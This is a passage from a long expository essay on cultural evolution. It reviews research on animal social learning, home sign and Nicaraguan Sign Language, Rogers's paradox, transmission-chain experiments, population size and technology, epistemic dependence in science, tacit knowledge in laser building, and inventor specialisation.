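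The participants had also used knives and seen broken bottles all their lives, so they already knew that a sharp edge will cut a rope and that glass breaks into sharp pieces. They only had to work out how to produce an edge with the objects in the room, which is a smaller step than the one our ancestors took. Tests on apes, which lack this background, have had mixed results. Untrained orangutans came up with one of the knapping techniques, but chimpanzees in a similar test made no flakes.

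Some researchers have also argued that learning to make early stone tools alone was so risky and demanding that natural selection should have favoured individuals who could copy the know-how from others. Knappers risked cutting themselves, had to find suitable stone, and spent time and energy they could have used to find food. Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025) reviewed this argument in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* and found it weak for the oldest flakes and early handaxes. They think a young toolmaker could have learned from others which stones to use and where to find them, as apes learn about food, and then worked out how to strike them without copying anyone.

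Tennie and his co-authors place the limit of what people can work out alone at later tools. They say no one doubts that bows and arrows required refined social learning, and thin, symmetrical handaxes take modern people a long time to master even with expert teaching. In *3.3 Million Years of Stone Tool Complexity* (2024), Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make different tools and compared them with what apes and inexperienced human knappers achieve. They found that ancient tools clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago.

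Despite his results about flakes, Tennie agrees with Boyd and colleagues that people today depend on techniques they could not have invented alone. Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, defended the role of copying after the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that others had overstated it. The two camps disagree about how far back this dependence goes and whether other animals share any of it.

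### Bees and chimpanzees

Two experiments published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a two-tabbed box containing sugar solution. Pushing the red tab turned the lid and exposed the sugar, but a blue tab blocked the red one, so a bee first had to push the blue tab without a reward.

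Three bee colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. In an earlier experiment, however, some bees opened a box without a demonstrator when it needed only a single push (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*).

The researchers took about two days to train a bee to open the new box, and succeeded only by putting extra sugar under the blue tab and later removing it. They then let each of 15 untrained bees forage alongside a trained one. Five learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for pushing the blue tab. All five had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Five other bees had demonstrators that made two separate pushes, and none of them learned to open the box.

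The squeezing bees had in effect turned two steps into one, and a bee following closely behind would have made much the same movement without imitating them. This result fits the subtitle of Nityananda's (2024) review *Social learning and culture in bees*, "Simple mechanisms, complex outcomes". The demonstrator supplied a way past a step that brought no reward. Many human techniques contain such steps, usually far more of them. Someone who scrapes and stretches a caribou hide gets no reward until the coat is finished.

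van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole in the drawer and let the drawer close. For three months each group had a working box with about 75 balls around it, and no chimpanzee solved it. The researchers then taught one female in each group, over eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch. In the next two months 14 of the other 64 learned the skill, each after seeing it done at least nine times. Watching was no guarantee of success, as one chimpanzee saw 406 successful attempts and never managed it herself.

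The primatologist Frans de Waal told Scientific American that he hoped the debate over whether chimpanzees can use social information to acquire new skills "is now over" (*Scientists Thought Only Humans Learn Complex Behaviors from Others. They Were Wrong*). Whether it is over depends on how much one can conclude from animals that failed to invent something, which researchers had already argued about. Kathelijne Koops and colleagues had left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees for more than a year, and none cracked a nut. Tennie and Call (2024) objected in *Refocusing the Debate* that the chimpanzees clearly had no interest in eating the nuts. They had also argued that chimpanzees may need to start learning to crack nuts when they are young.

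These objections are weaker against the Zambian experiment, because animals that failed at first later learned, so neither age nor indifference can explain their failure. Both groups also broke the lid off their box in the first week to get at the peanuts. But the second phase changed the box's setup as well as adding a demonstrator. At first the box stood in the woods and released peanuts automatically. Later it hung on the mesh beside the indoor quarters, and a person put the peanuts in place after each success. No group had the box in its new position without a trained chimpanzee, so some of the improvement could have come from the move. Thieves also took the recordings of hundreds of early attempts, so it is hard to check how close the animals had come to succeeding.

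Even if every chimpanzee tested had failed, that would not show that no chimpanzee could solve the box. If 3% of chimpanzees could solve it within three months, independently of one another, a sample of 66 would still contain no solver about 13% of the time. The researchers left the boxes in place for another eight months and never found a ball inside, which makes it less likely that any of these chimpanzees could solve it, although the researchers did not monitor this period closely. Bridges and colleagues likewise concede that one bee in a million might solve their box, but their longest test outlasted the average bee's foraging life of about eight days.

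It is also unclear what the chimpanzees learned. A chimpanzee that noticed only that the balls mattered could have worked out the rest by itself, and van Leeuwen and colleagues say further studies need to settle whether the animals copied the whole sequence. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen calls the experiment "only one study" and says humans are much more inclined to learn from one another. Still, the two experiments make it harder to define human culture as the only kind in which learners acquire things they could not have invented. Human culture may differ more in how far people can go beyond what an individual could invent.

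### Languages without a model

Language is the clearest case of a skill that people partly invent and partly need others for. Most deaf children have hearing parents. Those who cannot hear speech well enough to learn it, and have nobody around them who uses a sign language, have no language to copy. They usually start communicating with their own gestures, which researchers call home sign.

*Spontaneous Sign Systems Created by Deaf Children in Two Cultures* (Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander, 1998) compares four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children combined gestures into sentences and tended to put them in a consistent order, such as indicating a snack before making a gesture for eating. In structure, the children's gestures were more like those of the children in the other country than those of their own mothers. The mothers gestured as they spoke,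 which gave the children something to start from, but the children did not get the sentence structure from them. A basic grammar therefore looks like what Tennie calls a latent solution.

Home sign also has limits, even for adults who have used it all their lives. In *Number without a Language Model* (2011), Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four adult home signers in Nicaragua who had jobs, handled money and lived among people who could count. The signers used their fingers to communicate about numbers, but often held up the wrong number for groups of more than three. They also made mistakes when they had to lay out as many objects as someone else had, so the difficulty was not only in communicating. Living among people who count was not enough for them to invent counting, perhaps because they had no list of number words to learn.

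Before the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had few chances to meet each other. A special school in Managua then began to bring deaf children together, and a vocational school followed. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and had little success, but the children gestured to each other in the playground and on the bus. Their various home signs converged into a shared system that became Nicaraguan Sign Language, and each new intake of children learned it from those already there.

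Because the first signers were still alive, researchers could compare them with later ones. In *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers, ten from each of three successive cohorts, and to ten hearing Spanish speakers. They looked at how people described events such as a ball rolling down a hill. The Spanish speakers showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture, circling a hand as it moved downward. The oldest signers mostly did the same. Signers from the two later cohorts usually made one sign for rolling, then another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because a signer can combine them with others to say that something rolled upwards or slid down.

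The older signers seldom did this, so the later children must have contributed it themselves. But they were able to do so because they arrived young and found a language already in use. Children with home sign were just as inventive but lacked that starting point. Researchers disagree about how much young children contributed. Laura Polich, in *The Emergence of the Deaf Community in Nicaragua* (2005), gives a larger role to the adolescents and adults who began to meet regularly outside school.

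In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that language also affects how well people understand what others believe. They gave signers a task that required them to realise that another person was mistaken, which hearing children can usually do by about age five. Adults who had learned the earliest form of their sign language as children had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they failed the task despite decades of dealing with other people. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs and did better on the task.

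## How does a group come to know more than any member could discover?

The Nicaraguan signers developed their language further than any home signer did because each cohort started from the language passed on to it. Tools and techniques can build up in a similar way. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, after the device that lets a wheel turn forwards but stops it from slipping back.

### The ratchet

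Suppose a girl learns to weave a fish trap by copying her aunt's, strand for strand. One season she runs short of cane, so she makes the mouth narrower, and fewer fish escape. Her neighbours notice her catch and copy her trap instead of her aunt's. Years later, someone adds a bait pouch like the ones on the local crab traps. The next child to learn the design gets all of these ideas, though nobody had more than one of them.

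Faithful copying preserved the aunt's design long enough for someone to improve it. The improvement was partly luck, and it spread because people could see which trap caught more fish. The bait pouch recombined two existing techniques. Colagè and d'Errico add that people chain techniques together and put old ones to new uses.

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (Montrey and Shultz, 2020) argues that faithful copying probably matters far more than how efficiently people make improvements. The more a group knows, the more it has to reinvent when copying fails. Suppose a technique has 20 steps and learners get each step right 95% of the time. Only 36% of them will get the whole technique right, and the chance of it passing intact through five learners in a row is under 1%. If they get each step right 99% of the time, that chance rises to about 37%.

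Montrey and Shultz also model learners who see only the results of what others do and have to infer the rest. Suppose novices expect a good spear to be one metre long, but the group has found that two metres is better. A novice who sees a few of the group's spears will settle on slightly less than two metres, because she still gives some weight to her first guess. The next novice sees her shorter spears and makes hers shorter still. The improvement gradually disappears unless learners copy the makers' judgement of the right length, for instance because the makers tell them.

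Some tools don't need such careful copying. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that simple tools can improve even when learners only try to reproduce the finished object, because they can infer how to make a pot, for example, from its shape. They could not infer how to prepare the poison from a poisoned arrow.

Online programming contests in which people copied each other's code provide a record of how members of a group build on each other's work. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that every entry except the first contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and that only 3.8% of entries consisted of at least half new lines. Two entries in the same contest shared 200 lines on average, but two from different contests shared only 8, so the shared programming language does not explain the overlap. Participants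 strongly preferred to copy whoever was in the lead, so good code spread far more than bad code.

### Rogers's model

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copying need not benefit a group, even though copiers avoid the time and danger of finding things out for themselves. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, which has to choose between two behaviours. The right one for the current environment brings a benefit b, and the wrong one does equal harm. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the time or danger involved causes them a loss c. Copiers avoid this loss and do whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. In each generation, the environment is disturbed with probability u, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right.

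A copier's information is current if there has been no disturbance since someone learned it directly from the environment. Call the probability of this q, and the share of copiers in the population p. With probability 1 − p, a copier picks an individual learner, whose information was current a generation ago. With probability p, she picks another copier, whose information was current with probability q. Either way, it stays current only if there has been no disturbance since then, which has probability 1 − u. So q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq], which rearranges to:

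q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p)

Outdated information is right half the time, no better than a guess, so its benefits and harms cancel out on average. A copier's expected gain is therefore bq, while an individual learner's is b − c. If copiers do better, natural selection makes them more common, but then fewer snerdwumps check the environment and q falls. If copiers do worse, they become rarer and q rises. The mix settles where both types gain the same amount, at q = 1 − c/b.

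If b is 10 points and c is 2, then c/b is 0.2 and an individual learner always ends up with 8 points. If u is 0.1, the first copier in a population of individual learners has current information 90% of the time and so averages 9 points. Copying spreads until q, the chance that a copier's information is current, falls to 0.8 and copiers also average 8 points. The table shows the resulting mix of copiers and individual learners.

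| | Nobody copies | u = 0.1 | u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who copy | 0% | 56% | 96% |
| Share who behave correctly | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Average gain | 8 points | 8 points | 8 points |

When disturbances are rarer, snerdwumps copy more, but they gain no more than if nobody copied. They are also wrong slightly more often, because so few check for themselves. This result became known as Rogers's paradox. *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating it, compares copiers to birds that follow others to food without helping to find it.

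In the last column of the model, 96% of individuals learned from someone else, yet the population knows nothing that one individual could not have found out for 2 points. Similarly, Hadza foragers credit other people for about 95% of their subsistence tasks, but this does not show that the Hadza know more than one person could discover. Whether they do depends on what happens to knowledge as people pass it on.

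### What makes copying worthwhile

Rogers did not think human culture was useless. He concluded that if it is an advantage, the reason must be something his model left out, and he listed four possibilities. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely to be copied than others, learners do not prefer useful behaviours, nobody improves on what they copy, and nobody considers how good the available information is before deciding whether to copy.

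In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Boyd and Richerson found that Rogers's result holds as long as the only benefit of copying is that it spares copiers the effort of learning for themselves. Copying raises average fitness if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. This can happen if people learn selectively, relying on their own evidence when it is clear and copying when it isn't, or if they start from what others have worked out and improve on it.

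Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy in which an individual copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the example with u = 0.1, suppose everyone does this and can tell whether a behaviour works without losing any points. The right behaviour changes in only 5% of generations, since half of all disturbances leave it as it was. Individuals therefore lose the 2 points only 5% of the time, and gain 9.9 points on average instead of 8. Enquist and colleagues found that, even with mistakes in both kinds of learning, the strategy still resists invasion by the others unless copying is very inaccurate or loses many more points than learning alone, or the environment is very changeable.

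Critical learners escape the paradox, but each of them still knows only what an individual learner could have found. For the group to know more, people have to add to what they copy. If each person can make only one improvement in a lifetime, the tenth person in a line of learners who each pass on everything they know will end up with ten improvements, while someone who learns alone will have only one.

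### The strategy tournament

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) organised a computer tournament, described in *Why Copy Others?*, to find out how best to combine copying with learning alone. People competed for a prize of 10,000 euros by submitting 104 strategies for simulated individuals to follow. In each round, an individual could try out a new behaviour, observe someone else's, or use one it already knew. Only the last of these earned a payoff. There were 100 possible behaviours, and their payoffs changed over time.

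Strategies that relied heavily on copying did remarkably well, even when learning alone carried no greater penalty, although most theories had predicted that a mixture of the two would win. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely from others and gave less weight to older information. *Why Copy Others?* explains that individuals often performed the best behaviour they knew, so they inadvertently filtered information for copiers. Rogers's snerdwumps can't filter information this way because they have only one behaviour each.

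In a later tournament, strategies could also refine behaviours they already knew. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports that refined behaviours brought greater rewards, but refining was generally not worthwhile. While behaviour was still improving, the best strategies refined only under certain conditions. Once there was a lot of refinement, simple copying did well. This brings back part of Rogers's problem, because someone has to do the work of making improvements that everyone else can copy.

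Real people seem to copy less than these strategies did. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that people in experiments copy less than they should to do as well as possible. Their reluctance might help the group if some of them find something new.

### Groups in the laboratory

Researchers have tried to recreate the ratchet with small groups whose members they gradually replace. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen pioneered these experiments. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one in which groups of four built towers from spaghetti and plasticine. The towers became taller as newcomers replaced earlier builders.

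Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, tested whether learners do better with more people to learn from. In their first experiment, beginners learned to use an image-editing tool over ten laboratory generations, each learning from either one or five members of the previous generation. Those with five demonstrators became increasingly skilled over the generations, while those with one did not improve. The second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots, and later generations lost the skill faster when each learner had one demonstrator instead of five. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five demonstrators was better than everyone with one.

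In the first experiment, participants with five demonstrators combined what they learned from them. Having more people to learn from therefore makes it more likely that one of them is good, and also lets learners combine knowledge from several of them.

*The Cultural Transmission of Technological Skills*, by Derex and Morgan, describes an experiment in which Derex and colleagues showed groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were more likely to improve the tools, less likely to make them worse, and more likely to keep making both kinds. Most such experiments have found a benefit from larger groups, though Derex and Morgan list two that did not.

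*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) compared groups with isolated individuals and found that groups produced more complex virtual artefacts than any individual did in the same amount of time. A group puts in more total hours of work than one person, which makes the comparison uneven. But this difference also explains much of what real societies know, since no one lives long enough to do as much experimenting as many people can do together.

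It is less clear that these results apply to crafts that take years to master. Derex and Morgan argue that most experiments test how people pass on knowledge rather than skill. Participants asked to improve a paper aeroplane, for example, could already fold paper. In the experiment by Morgan and colleagues on stone flakes, people spent at most 30 minutes making tools, but knappers go on improving for decades. Derex and Morgan expect the risk of losing a skill to depend on group size too, but think that skills probably improve more slowly because they are harder to pass on.

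### Does anyone have to understand the technique?

Boyd and colleagues argued that people often do not understand why their techniques work. If so, techniques must be able to keep improving without that understanding. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019). ASU News describes the task in *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel reach the bottom of a ramp as quickly as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 transmission chains of five people. Each person made five attempts, and the next person saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

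The wheels became faster along the chains of participants. But when the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would roll faster, later participants did no better than earlier ones. In other chains, people could also write down a theory for the next person, though this did not help much. A wheel's speed depends on both how close the weights are to the hub and where its centre of mass is at the start, and people who received a theory about one of these tended to neglect the other.

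François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the experiment in *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (2021), but found that understanding increased as the wheels improved. They argue that people learn from a design and improve it using technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects affect one another. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* treats the question as unsettled because of these conflicting results. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a wider split between researchers who think complex technology could develop without explicit causal understanding and others who think it could not.

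The two wheel experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. If wheels improved in one experiment without participants understanding them better, better understanding is not necessary for that kind of improvement, even if it often helps. Osiurak's result does not settle whether people built faster wheels because they understood them, or understood them better because they inherited faster wheels to study.

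The task was also well suited to improvement without understanding. Participants learned the speed after every attempt, so they could keep whichever arrangement was faster. A cook who changes how she prepares a slow-acting poisonous root gets no such feedback, and may not connect an illness years later with her cooking. This makes selection weaker, but it doesn't mean the cook can work out the chemistry instead.

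Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people partly understand their techniques. In *The Role of Causal Knowledge in the Evolution of Traditional Technology* (2021), Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza men how a bow's design affects its performance. The men knew about some of the mechanical relationships but not others. This counts equally against the view that bow makers copy blindly and the view that they or their ancestors worked out the whole design by reasoning.

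Partial understanding can still be valuable. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* suggests that people in a basket-making experiment needed to reason about cause and effect to plan their first baskets and refine them later. Derex and Boyd likewise found that reasoning was important in producing innovations, even though groups outdid individuals. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who has copied a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when the usual materials run out.

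### Population size and the Tasmanian case

If larger groups do better in the laboratory, a society that shrinks or becomes isolated might lose technology. Joseph Henrich proposed in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish remains appear in older Tasmanian sites but disappear from the record roughly 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits known.

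In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be, and the following generation copies that person. If a typical copy falls short by α, β measures how much the copies vary, and N people are learning, average skill changes each generation by:

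−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). This means about 620 people when α is 7 times β, about 1,670 when it is 8 times β, and about 4,550 when it is 9 times β, so harder techniques need many more learners. A population of 4,000, which is about what Henrich assumed for Tasmania, could keep improving at a technique with a ratio of 8 but would gradually get worse at one with a ratio of 9, even if its people remained just as intelligent. Henrich drew a similar lesson from experiments by Muthukrishna and colleagues, saying in a news report reprinted by History News Network that "it's better to be social than smart" for producing complex tools.

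*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) questions the model itself, arguing that it works as claimed only if one assumes implausibly high levels of skill. The paper favours an alternative, the risk hypothesis, that people make tools with more parts when they need the tools to work better. An Inuit hunter who loses a seal may go hungry, so a harpoon with a detachable head is worth the trouble. Tasmanians with plenty of shellfish and seals may have given up fishing because it was no longer worth their time. On this view, a simple toolkit does not show that anyone forgot how to make a better one.

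Comparisons between real societies have not resolved the dispute. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied ten island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, with 1,500. Derex and Morgan count four studies of living or past populations that support an effect of population size and four that do not. The effect is hard to test partly because people also learn from people on neighbouring islands, so an island's population may be very different from the number of people sharing ideas.

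Tasmania is a poor test of Henrich's explanation because it is a single case in which isolation, environment and population all differed from the mainland. Archaeologists can see that bone tools disappeared, but not why people stopped making them. The laboratory evidence that small groups lose skills is stronger, but it shows only that the explanation could be right.

More contact can also hold a group back, because people who can see everyone else's work tend to settle on the same solution, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine. Derex and Morgan found that simulated groups accumulated most when they were partly connected, with enough contact to prevent losses but not so much that everyone did the same thing. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* likewise reports that more divided networks help people recombine ideas into valuable products, but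 make those products slower to spread and more likely to die out.

Even a large, well-connected group may reach a limit. Each generation has to learn what is already known before adding to it, and this takes longer as knowledge grows. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports simulations in which complexity levelled off for this reason. The limit was highest when learners picked the best version of each technique separately, and lower when they copied everything from the most successful person, including bad habits. People can get around the limit by specialising, so that nobody has to learn everything.

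### Is human culture open-ended?

Morgan and Feldman give leafcutter ants as one example of accumulation in other species. A young queen leaving to found a colony takes some of her mother's fungus with her, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become different from its wild relatives. Changes have accumulated, but only in the fungus and how the ants farm it. Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture is distinctive because there is no obvious limit to what it can include. They suggest this is because people can plan and carry out long sequences of actions with goals nested inside one another, which lets them build new behaviours out of old ones.

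*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* explains how a culture can accumulate improvements and still reach a limit. Chimpanzees in some places bite the ends of branches to make crude spears. In principle, they could make sharper spears for a while by inventing better ways to bite and passing them on. But biting crushes and dampens the wood, so no amount of practice or faithful copying would get the spears past a certain sharpness. To go further, the chimpanzees would have to exploit a different natural phenomenon, for example by cutting the wood with a stone flake or hardening it in a fire. According to the paper, human culture is open-ended because people keep discovering new phenomena to exploit.

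This distinction also limits what we can conclude from the wheel experiment. Participants could move four weights, but could not grease the axle or replace the wheel with a sledge. They were optimising a design someone else had given them, which may have required much less understanding than inventing something new.

Open-endedness is hard to demonstrate, because nobody can observe an endless process. Researchers can show that a pigeon's route can improve only so far, since no route is shorter than a straight line, but they can't prove that human technology has no limit just because it hasn't reached one yet. The past record is also less clear than it seems. *Complexity and technological evolution* examines two studies that others have cited as evidence that human culture is cumulative. One counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, and the other traced how inventions such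 as the transistor built on earlier ones. Neither measured whether the technology had become more complex. They do show that people kept producing new things from what they had inherited, which is closer to what Morgan and Feldman mean by open-ended.

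## What do schools, writing and science add?

Nobody in a large society learns everything it knows, so people rely on books, institutions and other specialists for the rest.

Writing lets knowledge survive periods when hardly anyone is interested in it. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and most biologists ignored them. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results and drew attention to his paper. If Mendel had only taught his findings to an apprentice, one uninterested generation could have lost them.

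### Results that no single scientist can check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists depend on each other for most of what they know. His main example in *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator, which led to an article with 99 authors. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. The team then split into five groups and measured 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 they wanted. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven 40-year careers.

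Even with seven careers' worth of time, one physicist would have lacked some of the skills the experiment required. All the authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory in response to the results. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

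Hardwig starts with a simpler case. Suppose Ann has done the research needed to show that a drug does not cure cancer. Ben has not seen her evidence and might not understand it, but he has good reason to think that she did the research properly. Hardwig says that Ben then has a good reason to believe her conclusion, although this reason is not itself evidence about the drug, since it does not strengthen the case against it. If Ben's belief is not rational, then neither are most beliefs in any complex society, and people become less rational as their society learns more.

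Scientists are often in Ben's position. They rarely repeat a colleague's experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong. When a result depends on the work of several people who each take the others' findings on trust, it is unclear who knows it. Hardwig leaves the reader to choose between two answers. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows it and no member does.

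Hardwig accepts that non-experts will sometimes be misled, because they can spot only the more obvious frauds. He adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Testimony therefore cannot replace observation. Somebody had to look at the photographs of particle tracks, though each physicist looked at only some of them.

The physicists' collaboration and the improvement of a fish trap over generations are different ways for a group to know more than its members. Even if every physicist had learned perfectly from her own teachers, they would still have had to combine their work to make the measurement. Meir Finkel and Ehud Lamm (2025) distinguish the two in the subtitle of *Cultural evolution beyond the individual*, "what human collective knowledge adds to high fidelity copying".

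### How well do people understand everyday devices?

People rely on other people's understanding so routinely that they can mistake it for their own. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

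Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion. This is a mild reason to trust the interviews with foragers, which asked about procedures. A survey that asked whether people understood why their bows or medicines worked would be less trustworthy.

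People may also have understood the question differently at first. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?" Someone who knows how to use a zip might reasonably give herself a high rating, then lower it when she learns she must explain what the slider does to the teeth. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. Some of the fall in ratings may therefore come from people becoming more cautious in general, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much they don't know.

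*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also overestimate their understanding because they feel they know whatever they can easily look up. If so, the illusion is a side effect of easy access to information, which is itself useful. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. In his view, science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

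### What written accounts leave out

A reader can learn from an article only what its authors knew to include and were willing to share. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

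Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked in one. Collins added in his book *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody succeeded by learning from a middleman who had not built the laser himself.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained one reason for the failures. The laser had a large, heavy capacitor, and people working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode so long that its inductance, or resistance to sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

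Builders could also be too careful. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. But electrodes that a third laboratory filed roughly to shape worked, as did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American laboratory used.

Some of the failures happened simply because rivals withheld details. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. The study therefore cannot separate what the builders were unable to write down from what they chose to leave out. The length of the wire is not a strong example of tacit knowledge, since anyone who knew that it mattered could have put it in the instructions. A later article included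 scale drawings and lists of part numbers, but one laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors.

Contact did not guarantee success. Laboratories often failed after a visit and had to go back, and one group outside the seven gave up on a laser that seemed to be an exact copy of a working one. Even the people who had built working lasers did not fully understand them, and one had four conflicting theories of how they worked. A visitor had a better chance than a reader because she could see details that nobody had thought to mention and ask questions when her own laser failed.

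### Why inventors specialise

If each generation adds to what the next has to learn, inventors should train for longer, specialise more narrowly, or both. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge and, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), looked for it in the records of 2.9 million United States patents granted between 1963 and 1999.

The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, an increase of 35%. It rose in all 36 technological categories. The age at which inventors got their first patent also rose, by about 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed field between consecutive patents, which fell by about 6% per decade.

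The age figures are the weakest of these. Patents do not record inventors' ages, so Jones looked them up on a public records website and found about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors. Those he found were not a random sample. He also limited this analysis to people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, because his data began in 1975 and he might have mistaken an older inventor's later patent for her first.

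Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, about twice the 1.41 for amusement devices, but the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. The similar ages are surprising, because one might expect people to start inventing later in fields with much more to learn.

Jones explains this with a model in which the time an inventor spends in education is (bD)^ε. D is the depth of the field, meaning how much knowledge it has built up, b is the share of that knowledge she learns, and ε is a positive number that determines how quickly the time rises as she learns more. People choose the field where they expect to earn most, but crowding lowers earnings, so expected incomes even out across fields. Newcomers are then willing to train for about the same time in every field, so bD is about the same everywhere. If one field is twice as deep as another, its inventors can learn only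 about half as large a share of it and need colleagues who know the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, whose architecture Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed. They did not know how to turn it into a working chip, but their colleague Federico Faggin did.

Cheaper travel and communication could also have made teams larger. But Jones also found that patents from the same period have more inventors if they build on a larger tree of earlier patents, which cheaper travel and communication would not so easily explain. Jones's evidence supports the idea that inventors increasingly depend on each other because there is more to know, although it cannot show how much of the growth in teams this explains.

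### Simultaneous discovery

Different people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that the supply of very able people changes little from one generation to the next, while the knowledge they can draw on changes a great deal, so the timing of a discovery depends mostly on whether the necessary knowledge is available.

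The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that more than one scientist normally makes the same discovery independently, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because others gave up when they saw somebody else publish first.

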